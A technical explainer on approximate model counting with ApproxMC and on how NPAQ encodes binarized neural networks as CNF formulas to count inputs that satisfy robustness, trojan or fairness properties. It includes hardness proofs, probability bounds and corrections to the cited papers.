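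When an approximate count is enough, DNF is easier to handle than CNF. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found an efficient sampling method for DNF in the 1980s. It draws only from assignments that satisfy at least one of the ANDs, so it works even when solutions are rare, and it corrects for assignments that satisfy several. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, made such sampling at least a thousand times faster. These methods do not help with CNF, because a multiplicative guarantee for a formula does not carry over to its negation.

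There is also strong theoretical evidence that exact counting is harder than SAT. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi point out in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) that one exact count is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. The hierarchy starts with NP and continues with problems that alternate "there is" with "for all", such as whether some defence works against every attack. Approximate counting is much closer to SAT. Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s that a randomized algorithm can do it in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any SAT problem in a single step.

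### A binarized network can compute any formula

Baluta and colleagues prove that exact quantitative verification of binarized networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. They turn an arbitrary CNF formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true, so the number of inputs with output 1 equals the number of solutions to the formula.

The network represents true as $+1$ and false as $-1$. Each clause has one neuron, which adds up the clause's inputs with weight $+1$ for a plain variable and $-1$ for a negated one. If the clause has $m$ literals, the sum is $-m$ when all are false and at least $-m+2$ otherwise. Adding a bias of $m-1$ makes the total $-1$ in the first case and at least $1$ in the second. The neuron outputs $+1$ if its total is at least 0 and $-1$ otherwise, so it computes OR. The last neuron adds the outputs of all $n$ clause neurons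 and subtracts $n$. Its total is 0 if every clause is true and at most $-2$ otherwise, so the same output rule computes AND.

For the earlier formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land x_3$, the clause neurons compute the signs of $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and $x_3$, and the last neuron outputs 1 on the formula's three solutions, 011, 101 and 111.

The paper's preprint has two repairable mistakes in this construction. First, it sets the bias of the OR neuron to $m$. The total is then exactly 0 when all literals are false, so the neuron outputs $+1$ on every input, and the example network would accept all eight assignments instead of three. Setting the bias to $m-1$, or outputting $+1$ only when the total is above 0, corrects this.

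The second mistake is that the preprint allows occurrences of the same variable to have different values. It gives each occurrence its own input, but its property only requires the output to be 1. The formula $x_1 \land \lnot x_1$ has no solutions, yet the corresponding network accepts one assignment, in which the first occurrence of $x_1$ is true and the second is false. The property must also require all occurrences of a variable to have the same value.

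If the layers are fully connected, a clause neuron would also add up variables from other clauses, because weights of $+1$ and $-1$ leave no way to ignore an input. One solution, which is not in the paper, is to give every variable two inputs and have the property require them to be equal.

| Variable in the clause | Weights on its two inputs | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $+1, +1$ | $+2$ if true, $-2$ if false |
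| Negated | $-1, -1$ | $-2$ if true, $+2$ if false |
| Absent | $+1, -1$ | 0 |

The sum is $-2m$ if all literals are false and at least $-2m+4$ otherwise, so adding a bias of $2m-1$ computes OR. Each assignment corresponds to exactly one permitted input, so the counts agree. The preprint ends its proof by building a network verifier from a formula counter. A hardness result needs the reverse construction, which the equal counts also allow.

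A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme would meet the multiplicative guarantee in time polynomial in the size of the network, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The construction implies that no such scheme exists for this problem unless NP = RP, as Baluta and colleagues note. RP is the class of problems that can be solved by a polynomial-time randomized algorithm whose "yes" answers are always correct, but which may answer "no" up to half the time when the correct answer is "yes".

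To see why, suppose the scheme exists. Apart from a small chance of error, its estimate is 0 exactly when a formula has no solution, so it decides whether the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm can then set the first variable to true, run the scheme again, and switch the variable to false if the estimate is 0. Repeating this for each remaining variable produces a full assignment. If the algorithm answers "yes" only after checking that this assignment satisfies the formula, a "yes" is never wrong, so SAT would be in RP, and so would the rest of NP.

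This result rules out only efficient sampling with a multiplicative guarantee, although Baluta and colleagues use it to argue that Monte Carlo sampling lacks sound guarantees. The additive guarantee from Hoeffding's bound remains sound. The result also concerns the hardest networks of each size, so solutions may be easier to count for the networks people train in practice.

### What changed in October 2026

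The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with the counting algorithms that the first section mentioned. Lance Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for $k$-CNF formulas with $m$ clauses and any fixed $k$, as

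$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This does not affect the #P-hardness proof, which only translates formulas into networks and does not depend on how long counting takes. The condition NP = RP also remains, because it requires a polynomial-time algorithm and the new bound is far above any polynomial. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about $0.97n$. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow notes that whether P equals NP is still open and predicts that the new algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern SAT solvers.

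Fortnow explains that the speed-up does not extend to all NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Neural networks have the same difficulty because their formulas contain helper variables as well as inputs. A network that takes 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible inputs. If its formula had 10,000 variables in total, the algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from 10,000 to 100 to match a search through all the inputs.

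### Splitting the solutions at random

ApproxMC, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2013, divides the solutions into small groups, called cells, of roughly equal size. This is hard to do without knowing where the solutions are.

Fixing some of the variables would not work. Dividing the 19 trillion pictures that differ from the "7" in at most ten pixels by the values of 40 chosen pixels would give $2^{40}$ cells, or 1.1 trillion, with an average of nearly 18 pictures each. But a randomly chosen cell usually differs from the "7" on about 20 of the 40 pixels, and these pictures can differ on at most ten. About 99.9% of the cells are therefore empty, and the estimate is almost always 0.

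ApproxMC instead uses random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. Each constraint includes each variable with probability 1/2, and a coin toss decides whether the number of included variables that are true must be even or odd. An example is $x_1 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4 = 1$. Because of the coin toss, any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2.

Whether one solution satisfies the constraint is also independent of whether another does, a property called pairwise independence. Let $D$ be the set of variables on which the two solutions differ. They both satisfy the constraint or both violate it exactly when the constraint includes an even number of variables from $D$. Since $D$ is not empty, a random subset of it is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of members. So knowing whether one solution satisfies the constraint doesn't help predict whether the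 other does, however closely the solutions cluster.

With $m$ independent constraints there are $2^m$ cells, one for each combination of parities, and the coin tosses choose one of them. Let $N$ be the number of solutions and $Z$ the number in the chosen cell. Each solution is in the cell with probability $2^{-m}$, so the mean of $Z$ is $\mu = N/2^m$. For pairwise independent events the variances simply add up, so

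$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = N \cdot 2^{-m}(1-2^{-m}) \le \mu.$$

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a variable is at least a distance $d$ from its mean by its variance divided by $d^2$. The estimate $2^m Z$ is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of $N$ if $Z$ is within that factor of $\mu$. The lower limit, $\mu/(1+\varepsilon)$, is the nearer one, at a distance of $\mu\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which gives

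$$\Pr[\text{estimate outside the limits}] \le \frac{\mu}{\left(\mu\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^2} = \frac{(1+1/\varepsilon)^2}{\mu}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.8$ the numerator is 5.06, so a cell that averages 50 solutions gives a bad estimate at most about 10% of the time. The bound depends on the average per cell, not on $N$ or the number of inputs, so an average of 50 works as well for estimating a total of $2^{60}$ as for estimating 5,000.

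Chebyshev's inequality is weak, but the exponential bounds from the previous section need more independence than XOR constraints provide. Any three solutions satisfy a random XOR constraint independently of one another, but four may not. For example, whether 00, 01 and 10 satisfy a constraint always determines whether 11 does.

### The algorithm

For $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the usual settings, ApproxMC works as follows.

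1. A SAT solver lists solutions until it has 73 or there are no more. After each solution, the program adds a clause that excludes it. If there are fewer than 73, their exact number is the answer.
2. Otherwise, the program draws a sequence of random XOR constraints and finds the smallest $m$ for which fewer than 73 solutions satisfy the first $m$ of them.
3. It multiplies the number of those solutions by $2^m$.
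4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new constraints, nine times in all, and returns the median.

If the formula has helper variables, the program draws the constraints over only the original inputs and excludes each input it has already found, so the result is a projected count.

The limit of 73 comes from the formula

$$\frac{9.84\,(1+\varepsilon)(1+2\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 71.96 at $\varepsilon = 0.8$. Some older versions add 1, as Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, note, and rounding up then gives 73. The limit grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. It is about 1,300 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and over 100,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

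Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so the program can use binary search to find $m$ instead of trying every value in turn. For 100 input bits, this would need about seven listings per round, or at most about 4,600 solver calls over nine rounds. That is far fewer than $10^{18}$ random tests, but the guarantee limits only the number of calls, and a single call may take exponential time.

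The XOR constraints make the solver calls harder. Each includes half the variables on average, and *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (Meel and Akshay, 2020) reports that long constraints slow SAT solvers. Without helper variables, writing an XOR of 50 variables in CNF takes $2^{49}$ clauses. ApproxMC therefore runs on CryptoMiniSat, a solver that handles XOR constraints directly.

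Shorter constraints can invalidate the guarantee. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) criticizes a counter by Zhu and Ermon because their experiments used XORs of one, two or four variables, for which the proofs do not hold. An XOR of one variable fixes that variable, the same method that failed for the "7". Meel and Akshay designed constraints that are sparser than the standard ones but still random enough to keep the guarantee.

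### Counting 5,000 solutions

Suppose a formula has 5,000 solutions. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, an estimate is acceptable between 2,778 and 9,000. In one round, the cell might have at least 73 solutions after six constraints and exactly 42 after the seventh, so the estimate is $42 \times 128 = 5{,}376$. Another round might stop after six constraints with 68 solutions, making the estimate $68 \times 64 = 4{,}352$.

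The bound from Chebyshev's inequality assumes a fixed $m$, but ApproxMC chooses $m$ after seeing the cells, so the bound does not directly apply to such a round. A cell with unusually few solutions makes the program stop early, so the proof has to cover every point at which the program could stop.

| Constraints | Average in the cell | Acceptable count if the round stops here | Bound on the probability of a bad count |
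|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 156 | None, since 72 or fewer is too low | 2.1% |
| 6 | 78 | 44 to 72 | 5.9% |
| 7 | 39 | 22 to 70 | 11.9% |

The first two bounds use a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. The table also covers all other stopping points. If the round stops before the fifth constraint, the smaller cell after five constraints also has fewer than 73 solutions, which is the bad event in the first row. If the round continues past the seventh constraint, the cell after seven has at least 73 solutions, which is the bad event in the last row, even though the final estimate may still be acceptable. The bounds add up to 19.9%.

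The general proof has the same structure. It centres on the number of constraints $m^*$ at which the average cell first becomes small enough to fit comfortably under the limit, here seven. The limit's formula ensures that the average at that point is at least $4.92(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, so Chebyshev's inequality gives a failure probability of at most $1/4.92$. The averages are twice and four times as large with one and two constraints fewer, and the one-sided inequality gives $1/10.84$ and $1/20.68$. Stopping even earlier has a probability of at most $1/62.5$. The sum is

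$$\frac{1}{4.92}+\frac{1}{10.84}+\frac{1}{20.68}+\frac{1}{62.5} \approx 0.36.$$

A 36% chance of failure is far too high for one round, but the median reduces it. The median of nine estimates can be outside the limits only if at least five of them are. If each fails independently with probability 0.36, that happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.36^k\,0.64^{9-k} \approx 0.189,$$

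which is below $\delta = 0.2$. Seven rounds would give 0.217, so nine is the smallest odd number that works. The failure probability falls exponentially as rounds are added, and $\delta = 0.01$ takes between 60 and 70 of them. An average would not have the same effect, because one wildly wrong estimate can ruin it.

These bounds are conservative. For the 5,000 solutions, if each round fails 19.9% of the time, the median fails at most 2% of the time, well below the 20% that the settings allow. If the solutions fell into the cell fully independently, not just pairwise, even a single round would fail with probability less than 1 in 10,000. The first version of ApproxMC used a looser analysis and would have needed 137 rounds at these settings, with a limit of 52 solutions per cell.

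### Checking a randomized counter

The proof covers the algorithm, but a user relies on a complicated program that calls a SAT solver thousands of times. If the solver misses a solution, the count is wrong, and nothing in the output shows the error. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues addressed this by proving the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and by having each run produce a certificate.

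A certificate can prove that the program followed the algorithm, but not that a particular count is accurate, because a correct program can still draw unlucky random bits. A trusted source supplies these bits to both the counter and the checker. For each round, the certificate gives the number $m$ and two lists: at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first $m-1$ constraints, and all the solutions that satisfy the first $m$. The checker substitutes the listed solutions into the formula to verify them. The solver also supplies a proof that the second list is complete, which a separate verified program checks.

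The random bits fix the correct $m$ and the correct count in each round, so a faulty or malicious counter cannot bias the result. Tan and colleagues proved that the probability of the checker accepting a count outside the limits is at most $\delta$, whatever program wrote the certificate. Only the final value of $m$ in each round needs a proof that there are no further solutions, which reduces the work of checking. At $\delta = 0.2$, the whole run needs nine such proofs.

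They tested the system on 1,896 counting problems, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Program | Problems completed |
|---|---|
| ApproxMC | 1,211 |
| ApproxMC, writing certificates | 1,202 |
| Certificate checker | 1,018 of the 1,202 |

Writing certificates thus added very little overhead. Checking them took on average 4.6 times as long as counting, and most failures came from running out of memory. The best earlier method for checking proofs with XOR constraints would have certified only 623 of the problems.

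The work also uncovered errors that ApproxMC's developers and users had not reported. The random bits were slightly biased, some random seeds caused an infinite loop, and the published proof omitted the condition $\varepsilon \le 1$ for one of its four bounds. The most serious error was a bug in how CryptoMiniSat handled XOR constraints, which the usual random testing of the solver could not find. The bug arose during the development of BIRD, the version of the solver that NPAQ's counter uses, so NPAQ's 2019 counts may have come from affected code. The developers have since fixed all of them.

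A certificate for NPAQ would cover only the step from the formula to the count. It would not show that the formula describes the network correctly.

### Faster versions

ApproxMC has become considerably faster since NPAQ appeared. The sixth version uses a technique from *Rounding meets approximate model counting* (Yang and Meel, 2025). If the final cell has fewer solutions than a set minimum, the program uses the minimum instead. This corrects many underestimates, so each round is less likely to fail and fewer rounds are needed. Together with a program that finds a smaller set of variables for the constraints, the sixth version solved 1,787 of the 1,896 problems on which Tan and colleagues tested the older version. Their certificates do not cover either improvement.

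Lei and colleagues found that the constant 9.84 in the limit simplified the proof but did not make the program faster. They derived a condition that any choice of limit, minimum and number of rounds must satisfy for the guarantee to hold, then searched for the fastest choice that satisfies it. This made the sixth version 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast, depending on $\varepsilon$.

*Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) introduced the seventh version, which makes 14 times fewer calls to the SAT solver. On 2,247 problems, it solved 271 more than ApproxMC and was twice as fast. But it only works for $\varepsilon > 1$, where the estimate may be off by more than a factor of two. NPAQ's definition requires $\varepsilon \le 1$, so the seventh version cannot replace the counter in NPAQ without weakening NPAQ's guarantee. It would still be useful for a rough first answer,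 such as whether there are about a thousand bad inputs or a billion.

Exact counting is sometimes practical too. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) describes entries that run the exact counter Ganak for a fixed time and switch to ApproxMC if it doesn't finish. Approximate counting can still handle more large problems. *CSB* (2026) presents a counter for formulas over bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits such as machine integers. It counted the solutions to 418 of 661 problems in its exact mode and 640 in its approximate mode.

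## How does NPAQ encode a binarized network?

NPAQ translates a network into CNF in two steps that preserve the number of inputs that satisfy the property. It first turns each neuron into a cardinality constraint, which requires at least $k$ of a set of Boolean literals to be true. It then turns each constraint into clauses.

The first step comes from Narodytska and colleagues, who needed to know only whether a solution existed. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently proposed another translation into SAT at about the same time. Baluta and colleagues chose a different method for the second step and added an argument that the count stays the same.

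### From a neuron to a threshold

A BNN is a chain of blocks. Each internal block takes a list of +1s and −1s and outputs another such list. Every neuron in the block performs three operations:

1. The linear layer multiplies each input $v_j$ by its weight $w_j$, adds up the products and adds a bias $b$.
2. Batch normalization rescales the total. It makes training more stable, and after training it is a fixed formula with a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$, a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\gamma$.
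3. The sign function outputs +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

The bias and the four batch-normalization values are real numbers. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when

$$\alpha\,\frac{\langle v, w\rangle + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \gamma \ge 0,$$

where $\langle v, w\rangle$ is the sum of the products. If $\alpha$ is positive, rearranging gives

$$\langle v, w\rangle \ge T, \qquad T = \mu - b - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

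The five real numbers have become a single threshold. The left side is also simple. Each product is +1 if the input has the same sign as its weight and −1 if it has the opposite sign. If $a$ of the $n$ inputs match their weights, the sum is $a - (n-a) = 2a - n$, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

$$a \ge k, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{T+n}{2} \right\rceil.$$

The rounding is exact because $a$ is a whole number, although Baluta and colleagues call it a "sound approximation". But a real network computes in floating point, so it could disagree with the formula if $(T+n)/2$ is so close to a whole number that a floating-point error changes the result.

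NPAQ writes +1 as 1 and −1 as 0 to get a Boolean constraint. An input matches a weight of +1 when $x_j$ is true and a weight of −1 when $\lnot x_j$ is true, so the neuron is on exactly when at least $k$ of these $n$ literals are true.

Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with weights (1, 1, 1), bias −2, and batch-normalization values $\alpha = 0.8$, $\sigma = 1.0$, $\gamma = 2.0$ and $\mu = -0.37$. It outputs +1 when

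$$0.8\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-2+0.37)+2 \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad x_1+x_2+x_3 \ge -0.87.$$

So $k = \lceil(-0.87+3)/2\rceil = \lceil 1.065\rceil = 2$, and the neuron is on when at least 2 of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true. With one true input the sum is −1, just below the threshold, and with two it is 1.

### When the scale is negative

Training can make $\alpha$ negative. Dividing by it then reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is at most $T$. The number of matches must then be at most $(T+n)/2$, rounded down. "At most $j$ of $n$ literals are true" means the same as "at least $n-j$ of their negations are true", so the result is again a cardinality constraint.

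If the neuron above had $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\gamma = -2$, the threshold $T$ would still be −0.87, but the neuron would be on when at most one input is true, or equivalently when at least 2 of $\lnot x_1, \lnot x_2, \lnot x_3$ are true. For negative $\alpha$, Narodytska and colleagues correctly round down but print the inequality without reversing it. As printed, their rule would give "at least 1 of $x_1, x_2, x_3$", which is wrong on five of the eight inputs. The rules in the NPAQ paper only cover positive $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of $\gamma$.

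### Choosing the label

The output block computes a total for each class and picks the class with the largest, an operation called argmax. The encoding replaces argmax with pairwise comparisons. When classes $i$ and $j$ are compared, a neuron in the last internal block has no effect on the result if its weights to the two classes are equal, because it contributes the same amount to both totals. If the weights differ, the neuron raises one total relative to the other.

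Let $m$ be the number of neurons whose weights differ, and let $a$ of them favour class $i$. Each one shifts the difference between the totals by 2, so class $i$ scores at least as high as class $j$ when $2(2a-m) + b_i - b_j \ge 0$, which means

$$a \ge \left\lceil \frac{m}{2} + \frac{b_j-b_i}{4} \right\rceil.$$

NPAQ also encodes each comparison between classes $i$ and $j$ as a cardinality constraint, with a variable $ord_{ij}$ for the result. Class $i$ is the label if $ord_{ij}$ is true for every $j$. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, two classes have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and biases −0.5 and 0.2. The classes' weights differ for both neurons, so $m = 2$ and the threshold is $\lceil 1.175\rceil = 2$. The first class is therefore the label only if the first neuron is on and the second is off.

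If two classes tie for first place, both meet the condition. Narodytska and colleagues assume this never happens. A tie requires the two classes' biases to differ by an even whole number, which is unlikely for biases learned as real numbers.

### A three-input network

The toy network from the first section has five internal neurons between its three inputs and its output. Its constraints are:

$$\begin{aligned}
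v_1 &\Leftrightarrow x_1+x_2+x_3 \ge 2\\
v_2 &\Leftrightarrow x_1+\lnot x_2+x_3 \ge 1\\
v_3 &\Leftrightarrow \lnot x_1+x_2+x_3 \ge 1\\
v_4 &\Leftrightarrow x_1+x_2+\lnot x_3 \ge 1\\
v_5 &\Leftrightarrow \lnot x_1+\lnot x_2+x_3 \ge 1\\
y &\Leftrightarrow v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4+v_5 \ge 5
\end{aligned}$$

The first neuron is the one worked out above. The output is 1 only if all five neurons are on. The first is off whenever fewer than two inputs are true, and the fifth is off only for 110, so the output can be 1 only for 011, 101 and 111. The preprint gives the fifth constraint in two forms, and only the one used here fits its truth table.

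Suppose an attacker wants inputs with $x_3 = 1$ to get the label 0. The property is $x_3 = 1 \land y = 0$, and the number of inputs that satisfy it shows how well the attack works. Changing the first neuron to require $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$ gives the altered copy of the network from the first section.

| Input $x_1x_2x_3$ | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
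| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs labelled 0 | 1 | 2 |

Setting the weight of $x_2$ to 0, which is how Baluta and colleagues describe the attack, would not produce this constraint by itself. With two inputs left, the threshold would fall to $\lceil(-0.87+2)/2\rceil = 1$, and the network would label all eight inputs as before. The attacker also has to keep the threshold at 2, for example by lowering the bias from −2 to −3.

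Baluta and colleagues also consider an attack that forces $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ to be always on. The first neuron already rejects every input that these three would reject, so the attack changes many weights but no labels, and the count stays at 1.

### Encoding the property

The properties fit the same format. For robustness, the original picture is fixed, so "pixel $j$ has changed" is the literal $x_j$ or $\lnot x_j$, and "at most two pixels have changed" is a cardinality constraint. For a trojan, a single-literal clause fixes each pixel of the trigger. A fairness property compares two people, so its formula contains two copies of the network.

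The formula must also exclude bit strings that do not represent a real input. In the census data that Baluta and colleagues use, three bits store a person's race, which has five categories, so three of the eight codes have no meaning. Without an extra constraint, the counter would count inputs that contain these codes.

### Sorting circuits

CNF has no short way of saying "at least $k$ of these are true" with the original variables alone. The direct translation requires a true literal in every group of $n-k+1$ literals. For 2 of 3, this takes three clauses:

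$$(x_1\lor x_2)\land(x_1\lor x_3)\land(x_2\lor x_3).$$

For 50 of 100, it takes about $10^{29}$.

Helper variables avoid this explosion. NPAQ uses cardinality networks, which are circuits that sort bits so that the 1s come first. The $k$th output is then 1 exactly when at least $k$ inputs are 1. These circuits are built from comparators, which take two bits and output the larger one first. A comparator's first output is the OR of its inputs, and its second is their AND.

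Larger circuits work like merge sort: they sort each half of the inputs and merge the results. Four bits need five comparators. For the input 0, 1, 1, 1:

1. Sort each pair. The pairs become 1, 0 and 1, 1.
2. Compare the first bits of the two pairs, which gives 1, 1, and the second bits, which gives 1, 0.
3. Compare the second output of the first comparison with the first output of the second. Both are 1.

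The sorted result is 1, 1, 1, 0. The third output is 1 and the fourth is 0, so exactly three inputs were true.

Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters instead. These have a variable $r_{i,j}$ that is true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true, defined by

$$r_{i,j} \Leftrightarrow r_{i-1,j} \lor (l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

For "at least 64 of 128", this takes 8,192 variables. A full sorting circuit for 128 bits has 1,471 comparators and therefore 2,942 output variables. A cardinality network can be even smaller because it needs only the first $k$ sorted outputs.

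### When helper variables change the count

A formula can keep its satisfiability and still gain solutions. The altered neuron's constraint $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$ has one solution, $x_1 = x_3 = 1$. A single comparator with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ can express it. To save clauses, cardinality networks describe each comparator in one direction only:

$$y_2 \Rightarrow x_1, \qquad y_2 \Rightarrow x_3, \qquad y_1 \Rightarrow (x_1 \lor x_3).$$

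Adding the clause $y_2$ forces $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be true. But $y_1$ can now be either 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions instead of one. This makes no difference to a SAT solver, but a counter would return twice the right number. Twenty independent free variables of this kind would multiply the count by about a million.

The solution is to count only the distinct values of $x_1$ and $x_3$, which gives 1 again. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equi-witnessable if this always works. The published version of the paper uses the name "equicardinality". Let $\varphi$ be a formula over variables $t$, and let $\psi$ be its encoding over $t$ and some helper variables. The encoding must meet two conditions:

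- Every solution of $\varphi$ can be extended to a solution of $\psi$ by choosing values for the helper variables.
- Every solution of $\psi$ becomes a solution of $\varphi$ when the helper variables are dropped.

Count preservation follows from these two conditions. Dropping the helper variables from all solutions of $\psi$ and removing duplicates leaves a set of assignments. By the first condition, this set contains every solution of $\varphi$, and by the second, it contains nothing else. So the projected count of $\psi$ equals the ordinary count of $\varphi$.

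### Combining the pieces

NPAQ encodes each constraint separately and joins the results with AND. Suppose $\psi_1$ encodes $\varphi_1$ and $\psi_2$ encodes $\varphi_2$, with no shared helper variables.

- Take any solution of $\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2$. It extends to a solution of $\psi_1$ and, separately, to a solution of $\psi_2$. The two extensions agree on all original variables and have no helper variables in common, so together they form a solution of $\psi_1 \land \psi_2$.
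- Any solution of $\psi_1 \land \psi_2$ solves both encodings. Dropping the helper variables therefore gives a solution of both $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$.

The combined encoding is therefore also equi-witnessable. This can fail if the encodings share helper variables. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both unrestricted, and two encodings use the same helper variable $h$, one with clauses for $h \Leftrightarrow x_1$ and the other with clauses for $h \Leftrightarrow x_2$. Each encoding preserves its own count of 2, but together they force $x_1 = x_2$, which leaves two solutions instead of four.

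The printed proof has a gap at this stage. Baluta and colleagues prove that a sorting circuit preserves the count of a constraint that must hold, but a neuron's constraint may also fail, and the neuron must then be off. The three one-way clauses ensure that $y_2$ is 0 when the constraint fails, but they also allow $y_2$ to be 0 when it holds. If the encoding used $y_2$ directly as the neuron's output, a neuron could be off when it should be on. In the three-input example, every input could then get the label 0, and the count of inputs with the trigger and that label would be 4 both before and after the attack.

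Adding the reverse clauses closes the gap:

$$x_1 \Rightarrow y_1, \qquad x_3 \Rightarrow y_1, \qquad (x_1\land x_3) \Rightarrow y_2.$$

The inputs then determine both outputs, and no variable is free. The gap is in the written argument and does not show that the tool produces wrong formulas.

### Why the guarantee carries over

With both directions in place, the proof that NPAQ meets its $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee has four steps.

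1. Each neuron, each comparison between classes and each part of the property has an equi-witnessable CNF encoding.
2. The encodings share no helper variables, so their conjunction is equi-witnessable too.
3. An input determines the value of every neuron, block by block, as well as the label, so counting distinct inputs gives exactly $|R(\varphi)|$.
4. ApproxMC estimates this projected count within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

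The encoding adds no error, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe only the counter. The steps are the same for any counter and any equi-witnessable encoding. The code page, *NPAQ*, documents an option that writes the formula and stops, so a user can pass the formula to another projected counter. Baluta and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that adder circuits and decision diagrams, two other ways of encoding cardinality constraints, are also equi-witnessable.

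### The size of the formula

A cardinality network for "at least $c$ of $n$" has on the order of $n\log^2 c$ variables and clauses. Baluta and colleagues treat $c$ as a constant, which gives about $mn$ for a layer of $m$ neurons with $n$ inputs each. The output block compares every pair of classes, which adds about $s^2n$ for $s$ classes. They therefore call the encoding linear in the size of the network.

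However, $c$ is often near $n/2$, so it grows as layers get wider. The formula size is linear only up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. This factor grows slowly, but the formulas are still large. NPAQ took at most about a minute to write each one. The largest it could handle had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, although no network in the experiments had more than 53,010 parameters.

### Why the weights must be discrete

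The encoding requires all weights to have the same size, so that the number of matches alone determines whether a neuron is on. For example, a neuron with inputs of +1 or −1 might be on when $0.9x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3 \ge 0.6$. The inputs (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) both have two matches, but their sums are 0.7 and −0.1. Only the first turns the neuron on, so no single value of $k$ can describe this neuron.

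A weight of 0 removes the input's literal from the constraint, and $n$ becomes the number of remaining inputs. The encoding therefore also works for networks with weights −1, 0 and 1, as long as their neurons output only +1 or −1.

In an ordinary network, the inputs and the signals between layers are real numbers. If a property holds throughout a region of inputs, infinitely many inputs have it, so the useful quantity is a volume or a probability instead of a count. A computer stores each number in only 32 or 16 bits, so in principle a formula could describe every operation exactly. But multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes thousands of logic gates, and a network performs at least one multiplication per weight.

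### Keeping neurons whole

Later work made counting for binarized networks more efficient by avoiding the translation into clauses. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that accepts each neuron as a single constraint, and connected it to ApproxMC. This encoding needs no sorting circuits, so its only variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs.

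For each neuron, the solver tracks how many literals are true and how many are unassigned. For example, a neuron might be on when at least 2 of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true. If the solver has set the neuron to "on" and $x_1$ to false, it can immediately conclude that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. If it has set two inputs to true, the neuron must be on. With a CNF encoding, the solver reaches the same conclusions through a chain of helper variables.

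Yang and colleagues tested their method on 960 robustness problems from the NPAQ benchmark, with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. They required a certificate for every count and gave each program 5,000 seconds per problem. Their method certified 86% of the counts, compared with 4% for the CNF version. The 4% does not measure how often NPAQ itself succeeds, because NPAQ produces no certificates and its own evaluation used a 24-hour limit.

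The new solver also did better when certificates were not checked. It proved that all 125 of the problems without a solution had none, taking at most 500 seconds on each, while CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, did so for 77 with the CNF encoding. Certification also exposed a bug in how the new solver handled neurons that are off.

Pseudo-Boolean constraints are another compact format. They are inequalities over Boolean variables with whole-number coefficients. The neuron in the example becomes

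$$x_1+x_2+x_3+2\,\lnot v_1 \ge 2, \qquad \lnot x_1+\lnot x_2+\lnot x_3+2\,v_1 \ge 2.$$

If $v_1$ is true, the second inequality always holds and the first requires two true inputs. If $v_1$ is false, the first always holds and the second requires two false inputs. The encoding again uses no helper variables.

Yang and Meel built an approximate counter for pseudo-Boolean formulas in 2021. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (2023) added an exact one, PBCount, and names binarized networks as a natural application. The coefficients in these formulas need not be 1, so the formulas can also describe neurons with larger whole-number weights, as long as the inputs and outputs are bits. This would cover more networks than NPAQ does, without a new theory of counting.

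### Logic gates and multi-bit networks

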